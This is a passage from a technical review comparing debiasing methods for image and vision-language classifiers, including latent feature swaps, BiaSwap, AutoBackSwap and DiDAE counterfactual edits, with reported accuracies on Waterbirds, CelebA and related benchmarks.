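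| Text descriptions | 95.30% | 94.41% | 67.13% | 73.99% | 89.47% |

All three sources raised worst-group accuracy considerably. Scenes from other test images raised it by 26 to 37 points across four sizes of CLIP. The added computation was less than 0.1% of what the model already uses for each image.

Text descriptions gave the best average accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water by 12 points. The scenes they describe may explain the drop. All eight Waterbirds descriptions that Peng and colleagues print as examples are of wet places, such as marshes, lagoons and lakes. If the rest are similar, the average scene matches "waterbird" better than "landbird", and subtracting its score pushes predictions towards "landbird" on every background. Landbirds make up most of the test set, so this can raise average accuracy even while lowering accuracy on waterbirds.

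The gains were smaller on UrbanCars. When the background did not match the type of car, the same CLIP model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to at most 48.0%. A larger model's accuracy rose only from 32.8% to 36.0%.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Peng and colleagues used a fixed random seed, reported the best round, and used different numbers of scenes for different models. They also chose the types of photographed scenes by hand to suit each dataset. As with the prompts in Rank2Replace, the method needs no labels for individual images but benefits from someone knowing which backgrounds matter.

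### Replacing the features that define the label

The methods so far replace context and keep the label, whereas Counterfactual Prompt Learning (*CPL*; He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the features that define the label, so that the label changes. It adapts CLIP to new tasks from a few examples. CLIP stays fixed, and training adjusts only a prompt (a short series of vectors placed before each class name) and a small network that adapts the prompt to each image.

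For each image, the method finds a partner with a different but similar description. A tiger cat might be paired with a tabby cat, but not with a jeep. It then mixes their feature vectors, *v* for the image and *v*⁻ for the partner:

*v′* = (1 − *u*) × *v* + *u* × *v*⁻

Each feature has a number in *u* that sets how much of that feature comes from the partner. The method looks for the smallest total replacement that makes a classifier assign the partner's label to *v′*. Training then adjusts the prompt so that the original description matches *v* and not *v′*. In one of the paper's examples, the descriptions of two train pictures differ only in that one mentions a barn, so the barn is the feature to replace.

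| | Context replacement | Counterfactual Prompt Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Features replaced | Those that should not affect the label | Those that should change the label |
| Label of the new vector | The recipient's | The partner's |
| Lesson for the model | Ignore the difference | Pay attention to the difference |

Both approaches depend on finding the right features, but a mistake affects each differently. The smallest change that alters a classifier's answer may be a change to spurious features. If the classifier relies on the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds, replacing the background may be the easiest way to change its answer. A method that looks for the smallest change would then treat the background as essential and train the prompt to pay more attention to it. Joshi and He found a related problem in edited texts, where changing only some of the robust features taught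 models to neglect the others.

He and colleagues compared their method with CoCoOp, an earlier way of learning prompts. On classes absent from the training data, their method averaged 84.54% accuracy over seven image datasets, compared with 81.83% for CoCoOp and 82.68% for CLIP without further training. In visual question answering with 1% of the training data, it reached 35.66%, compared with 28.51% for CoCoOp. About one percentage point of that gain came from adding the question type to the prompt.

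Accuracy also depended on the partner's similarity, and was 33.01% on the question-answering task when partners were chosen at random. None of these tests varied a known spurious cue independently of the label, so the improvements could reflect better use of a few examples rather than less reliance on shortcuts.

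## Comparison with counterfactual images

Image-space augmentation, like feature swapping, needs a way to tell the features that define the label from the cues that merely accompany it. Image-editing methods differ mainly in where they get that information.

### Generating the swapped picture

Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, made the swap in a latent space but decoded every result into an image before training on it. Like Lee and colleagues' method, BiaSwap needs no labels for the cue and assumes that networks learn the cue first. It has five steps:

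1. Train a biased classifier with GCE.
2. Give each training image a score, the absolute difference between the classifier's confidence and 1 if its answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. A confident right answer scores near 0 and a confident wrong one near 1. Images that score above the average count as bias-conflicting.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that splits an image into a content code and a style code and can decode any combination of the two.
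4. Combine the content of a bias-aligned image with the style of a bias-conflicting one, decode the result, and keep the label of the image that supplied the content.
5. Train a new classifier on the original and generated images with ordinary cross-entropy.

The autoencoder learns what counts as style by comparing small patches of the generated image with patches of the donor image. BiaSwap takes most patches from the regions that the biased classifier relied on, so the style code tends to contain the spurious cue. When patches were chosen at random instead, accuracy on bias-conflicting faces fell from 58.9% to 51.2%.

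The paper does not state whether the two images must share a label, but they probably do. Its examples pair a young woman with a young man, and one car with another. It also says that swapping two bias-aligned images only makes another bias-aligned image. That is true within a class, but giving a red 0 the colour of a blue 1 would break the correlation. BiaSwap therefore seems to be a same-label swap that takes donors with an unusual cue. This is much like the attribute-changing rule, except that the attribute is estimated.

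In one ablation, Kim and colleagues stopped using the estimate to choose pairs. Accuracy on unbiased digits fell from 86.0% to 43.0%, below the 48.8% for ordinary training. If the pairs shared a label, this result directly supports the earlier derivation that same-label swaps with random donors leave the link between cue and label intact.

The estimate itself is often wrong. The paper averages the estimate's precision and recall over both kinds of image. When 1% of the images are bias-conflicting, those averages imply that about 95% of the digits selected as bias-conflicting really were, but only about 32% of the faces and 22% of the Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

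#### BiaSwap and latent swapping on the same datasets

The table compares BiaSwap's results on unbiased test images with those of Lee and colleagues. The numbers in brackets are gains over ordinary training, as reported in the same paper.

| Dataset and bias-conflicting share | BiaSwap | Latent swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 85.8% (+53.1) | 65.2% (+30.0) |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 83.7% (+35.0) | 81.7% (+29.6) |
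| Colored MNIST, 2% | 85.3% (+22.7) | 84.8% (+18.9) |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 90.9% (+11.3) | 89.7% (+7.5) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 29.1% (+6.0) | 30.0% (+6.9) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 32.5% (+8.0) | 36.5% (+10.7) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 35.3% (+5.6) | 41.8% (+11.7) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 41.6% (+5.9) | 51.1% (+11.7) |

BiaSwap gained more on the digits and latent swapping gained more on the photographs, which is consistent with the accuracy of BiaSwap's estimates. However, the two papers' experiments differed. Both tested Learning from Failure, which scored 70.1% on the digits at 1% in Kim and colleagues' experiments but 61.9% in Lee and colleagues'. If Learning from Failure is used as the baseline instead of ordinary training, latent swapping has the larger lead on the digits in three of the four settings. The exception is the 0.5% setting, where BiaSwap did better than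 it did at 1% or 2% despite having fewer bias-conflicting donors. The BiaSwap paper does not explain this result.

On BFFHQ, BiaSwap gained 7.8 points with 1% bias-conflicting faces, and latent swapping gained 7.0 points with 0.5%. These results don't show that either method is better overall.

### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

AutoBackSwap, from Roder and Schweighofer, bases its separation on human labelling instead of a biased classifier. For Waterbirds, an annotator laid a 16-by-16 grid over each of 287 training images and marked every square that contained part of the bird. A small network, the detector, learned from these marks to locate the bird in all the other images.

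The method then separates the bird from the background in each image using two thresholds. A strict threshold cuts out the bird with as little background as possible, and a looser one removes the whole bird from the background. A generative model fills the resulting hole.

During training, AutoBackSwap rotates, resizes and moves a bird and pastes it onto one of these filled backgrounds. It chooses the background by picking one of the two classes at random and then a random image from that class. The classifier trains only on these composites, because the original images would bring back part of the correlation.

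The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with and without the bias-conflicting training images. The fourth method, by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, also edits images but needs an outline of the object in every training image.

| Method | All training images | No bias-conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
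| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining needs real images from all four groups, so it fails when two of them are empty. AutoBackSwap can fill the empty groups because it chooses a donor background regardless of the label of the image receiving it. The land backgrounds come from landbird images and the water backgrounds from waterbird images, so after swapping, each kind of bird appears on land half the time.

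The choice of donor rule matters little as long as the rule ignores the recipient's label. With all the training images, drawing donors from the whole dataset gave 93.1%, and using attribute labels to balance land and water gave 93.8%. This agrees with the derivation, in which all three rules remove the link between background and label when the classifier trains only on swapped samples.

Ignoring the label is not enough, though. Lee and colleagues' method also ignores the label, yet it did poorly when Seo and colleagues removed the bias-conflicting images from Waterbirds. The main difference is probably the annotator's marks, which identify the bird even when bird and background predict the label equally well.

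#### Errors in the cut-out

Roder and Schweighofer also tested biased labelling. Marking too many squares as bird, which kept some of the old background, reduced worst-group accuracy only slightly. Marking too few reduced it sharply, because parts of the bird were missing from the cut-out and could stay in the background. This matches the earlier linear model, in which leaked robust information could do the most harm.

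AutoBackSwap also can't remove a cue that lies on the object itself, as the researchers acknowledge.

#### How realistic the images need to be

Kim and colleagues argue that realistic images help with debiasing. They compared BiaSwap with an older technique that repaints every image in an unrelated style. On the digits at 1%, the older technique scored 40.8%, worse than ordinary training, while BiaSwap scored 83.7%. But the older technique also doesn't target the cue, so this result doesn't show that realism made the difference.

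Roder and Schweighofer's infilling test better isolates the effect of realism. Infilling with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour instead of a generative model lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Their composites also work well even though they can show a bird at an odd size or in an impossible place. Changing the right part of the image seems to matter more than making the result look natural, at least for backgrounds.

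### Whether edited images are enough

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav argue in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (July 2026) that a model can remain sensitive to the background even after edited images are added to its training data. They therefore add a stage that trains the model to represent different versions of the same object similarly.

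They first locate and cut out the object with two pretrained models, then use a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, two prompts ask for water scenes and two for land scenes. The new stage takes two versions of the same bird and minimises

−ln [exp(*s*⁺ / 0.2) / Σ exp(*s* / 0.2)]

where *s*⁺ is the cosine similarity between the representations of the two versions, and the sum covers one version's similarities to all the other images in the batch. The loss falls as the two versions become more alike and as different birds become less alike, including birds that share a background. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tune the network with GroupDRO, which requires group labels.

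The full method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training and 89.6% without the alignment stage. Yadav and colleagues take the 2.9-point drop as confirmation of their argument. It does suggest that alignment helps within their method, but it is a weak test of the wider claim, for three reasons:

- The version without alignment still uses GroupDRO, so it does not show what edited images do alone. The paper's own comparison lists GroupDRO without any generated images at 91.6%, which is higher than 89.6%.
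- The generated images already remove most of the correlation. If every picture matches its prompt, about 59% of the landbird images and 41% of the waterbird images show land, including the originals. Cramér's V falls from 0.87 to about 0.15.
- The researchers did not measure background sensitivity directly, for example by checking how often the prediction for one bird changes with its background.

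AutoBackSwap is evidence against the claim. It trains on edited images with ordinary cross-entropy, without an alignment stage or group labels, and reached 93.0% on the same benchmark with the same type of network. The half-point difference means little because the two results come from separate papers, but AutoBackSwap shows that edited images can be enough when they break the correlation and replace the originals.

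### Decoding a latent edit

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches with DiDAE, a method that edits a latent vector and then decodes it into an image. Decoding makes it possible to test whether the edit changes the feature it appears to change.

DiDAE starts with a frozen encoder, such as CLIP, and a dictionary of directions in its latent space. Each direction *v* ideally stands for one visual feature, and an image's coefficient *c* measures how much of that feature it has. An edit changes the vector *z* to

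*z′* = *z* + (*c′* − *c*) × *v*

where *c′* is the highest or lowest coefficient found in a set of real images. A diffusion model then decodes *z′*, using stored information about the original image to preserve details such as pose and layout.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using data in which a jet of water was a planted shortcut. For each direction, they counted three things:

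- **Latent flips**: edits that change the prediction of a simple linear model, which imitates the real classifier in the dictionary's latent space.
- **Flips after decoding**: edits whose decoded image changes the real classifier's prediction.
- **Verified flips**: flips after decoding in which the encoder also confirms that the intended coefficient moved the right way.

The water-jet direction had 444 latent flips, of which 109 remained after decoding and 92 passed verification. Another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", had 309 latent flips, but only 4 passed verification. It was the second most important direction for the classifier when judged by latent flips alone.

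#### What this implies for swaps without decoding

A swapped vector may also not correspond to any real image, or may correspond to one that a network would encode differently. Training on such vectors could make the robust head ignore changes that never occur in real inputs, while leaving it sensitive to changes that do. Neither Lee and colleagues' method nor GEAR has a decoder that could reveal this problem.

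The drop from 309 to 4 does not mean that about 99% of swaps are invalid, because the linear model only approximated the real classifier, which used features from a different encoder. The decoder may also have failed to draw some of the changes. DiDAE also pushes a coefficient to the edge of its range, while a swap uses a donor's actual spurious component, so each half of the new vector is realistic even if the combination is not.

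Developers could partly check a swap without a decoder by pasting one image's object onto another's background, encoding the composite, and comparing the result with the swapped vector. A large difference would show that the latent swap has a different effect from making the same change in the image itself.

#### Removing a direction or training on images

Bender and colleagues also compared a latent correction with an image-based one, using the same frozen encoder and the same kind of linear classifier. For the latent correction, they removed the spurious direction from every vector and retrained the classifier. For the image-based correction, they trained the classifier on decoded images in which only the spurious feature had changed. The table shows the share of the original error that each correction removed on balanced test data. The spurious feature is background brightness in the artificial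 squares and gender in CelebA.

| Correction | Artificial squares | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction from the vector | 53.4% | 22.6% |
| Train on decoded images | 84.7% | 70.6% |

The researchers attribute this to the encoder spreading a feature over several directions, so that removing one leaves traces in the others. When a decoded image passes through the encoder again, the classifier receives all the traces that the change produces. A latent swap has the same weakness as removal. Its encoders receive gradients from the swapped vectors, but they process only real, unedited inputs, so training includes no examples of how a new wall would alter the vector for the face.

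The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of images. An unbiased classifier filtered the decoded images, and a developer would not normally have one. The latent correction also deleted information instead of swapping it, and in Rank2Replace, replacing context worked better than deleting it.

### Editing text and images together

*COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) introduced an early set of counterfactual pairs for multimodal models. They replaced one noun in a caption, such as "remote" with "toy", and generated a picture for each caption while keeping the rest of the scene as similar as possible. These edits change the subject and keep the context, the reverse of a feature swap.

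Human annotators matched 73% of the pictures to the right caption. They matched 79% of the pictures made from original captions but 67% of those made from edited ones, so the editing added errors. Even so, Le and colleagues report that training CLIP on the pairs improved its results on several out-of-distribution datasets, and that including the pictures annotators had mismatched did no harm.

#### Fine-tuning on many kinds of shortcut

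In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vision-language model can learn to avoid shortcuts in general, whereas most studies train and test on the same shortcut. They collected image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and human reviewers identified the errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. For each question, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

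They then fine-tuned two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy on real images with unseen shortcuts and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen shortcuts | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Real images with shortcuts | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
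| Generated images with shortcuts | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen shortcuts but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models may need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions.

Another explanation is that the models learned a new shortcut. In every generated training picture, the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by avoiding the most obvious choice. This strategy would help with unseen shortcuts but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious choice is usually right. An any-label swap is less likely to cause this because it makes the cue uninformative instead of consistently misleading. Adding the generated pictures without the cue to the training data would help check this explanation.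 The test is also small, with about 25 real images in each split.

#### Masking words and regions

*Beyond Spurious Signals* edits raw inputs for sarcasm detection and sentiment analysis. A language model finds the words that carry the main meaning, and the method masks them so that only the context remains. For images, it masks the regions that a vision-language model attends to when describing the picture. It then trains the main model to give a wrong label from the context alone, to reduce its reliance on that context.

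On sarcasm detection, this training raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL model from 86.7% to 88.1%. A larger version with separate experts for text and images reached 88.4%, but took roughly three times as much compute to train and run.

The paper argues that editing latent representations is too coarse for this kind of work. It gives no experimental evidence, but the argument applies to methods such as GEAR, which replaces a modality's whole spurious component at once and so can't swap the word "movie" without changing other cues. The argument does not apply to DiDAE, which changes one latent direction at a time. Unlike a mask over a region, DiDAE can in principle separate features that overlap in the image, such as hair colour and gender. The paper also acknowledges that attention may not reliably locate spurious regions, so its own image edits may be imprecise.

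### Costs and requirements

None of these studies changes only where the edit takes place while keeping the network, data, donor rule and losses fixed. Seo and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' method as a baseline for their image editor, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

| | Latent swap | BiaSwap | AutoBackSwap | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it identifies the cue | Networks learn it first | Networks learn it first | A person marks the object in a few hundred images | A person or trusted model judges the edits |
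| Extra model to train | Bias branch | Biased classifier and autoencoder | Detector | Decoder, unless one exists |
| Works without bias-conflicting samples | Poorly | Slightly | Yes | Yes, in one test |
| Network processes the changed input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person can inspect the change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs tested | Images, text, audio, video, graphs | Images | Images | Images |

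The entries on bias-conflicting samples come from different datasets. BiaSwap raised accuracy from 49.6% to 52.4% on photographs of actions in unusual places, after training only on actions in their usual places. DiDAE removed 35% of the error on tissue scans in which the hospital had perfectly predicted the label, again with an unbiased classifier used to evaluate the images.

#### Computing and labelling

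Latent swaps take little compute because the swapped vectors pass only through the last layers of the network, not the encoders. Labelling for AutoBackSwap took one annotator a little over four hours, and the method fills each background only once. Yadav and colleagues generated about 19,000 pictures for Waterbirds, four for every training image. Le and colleagues produced 2.45 million pairs of pictures and kept 17,410, or about 1 in 140.

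Newer generators are faster. DiDAE made about 14 edited faces per second on one graphics processor, while an older method that searches for each edit by gradient descent made about one every 50 seconds. At these rates, the thousand images that DiDAE uses to correct a classifier would take just over a minute to make, compared with about 14 hours for the older method. These times don't include training the decoder.

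#### Inspection

Seeing an edit helps people decide which directions to remove, because the names alone can mislead them. When Bender and colleagues examined a classifier of railway cars, a direction named "bin" turned out to change the body of the car, so it was real evidence rather than a shortcut. A direction named "tracks" stood for a view down the rails, often with no car in the picture.

Checking every image is slow, so DiDAE also lets a person judge each direction once, from a sample of its edits. On the artificial squares, this worked as well as checking each image. On CelebA, the share of error removed fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions there mixed several features.

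#### Text and sound

*Beyond Spurious Signals* covers text as well as images, but none of the image-editing methods covers sound. Bender and colleagues expect their approach to extend to text if a suitable decoder exists, but they have not tested this. Latent swapping already covers images, text and sound, although GEAR's swap added less than a point of accuracy.
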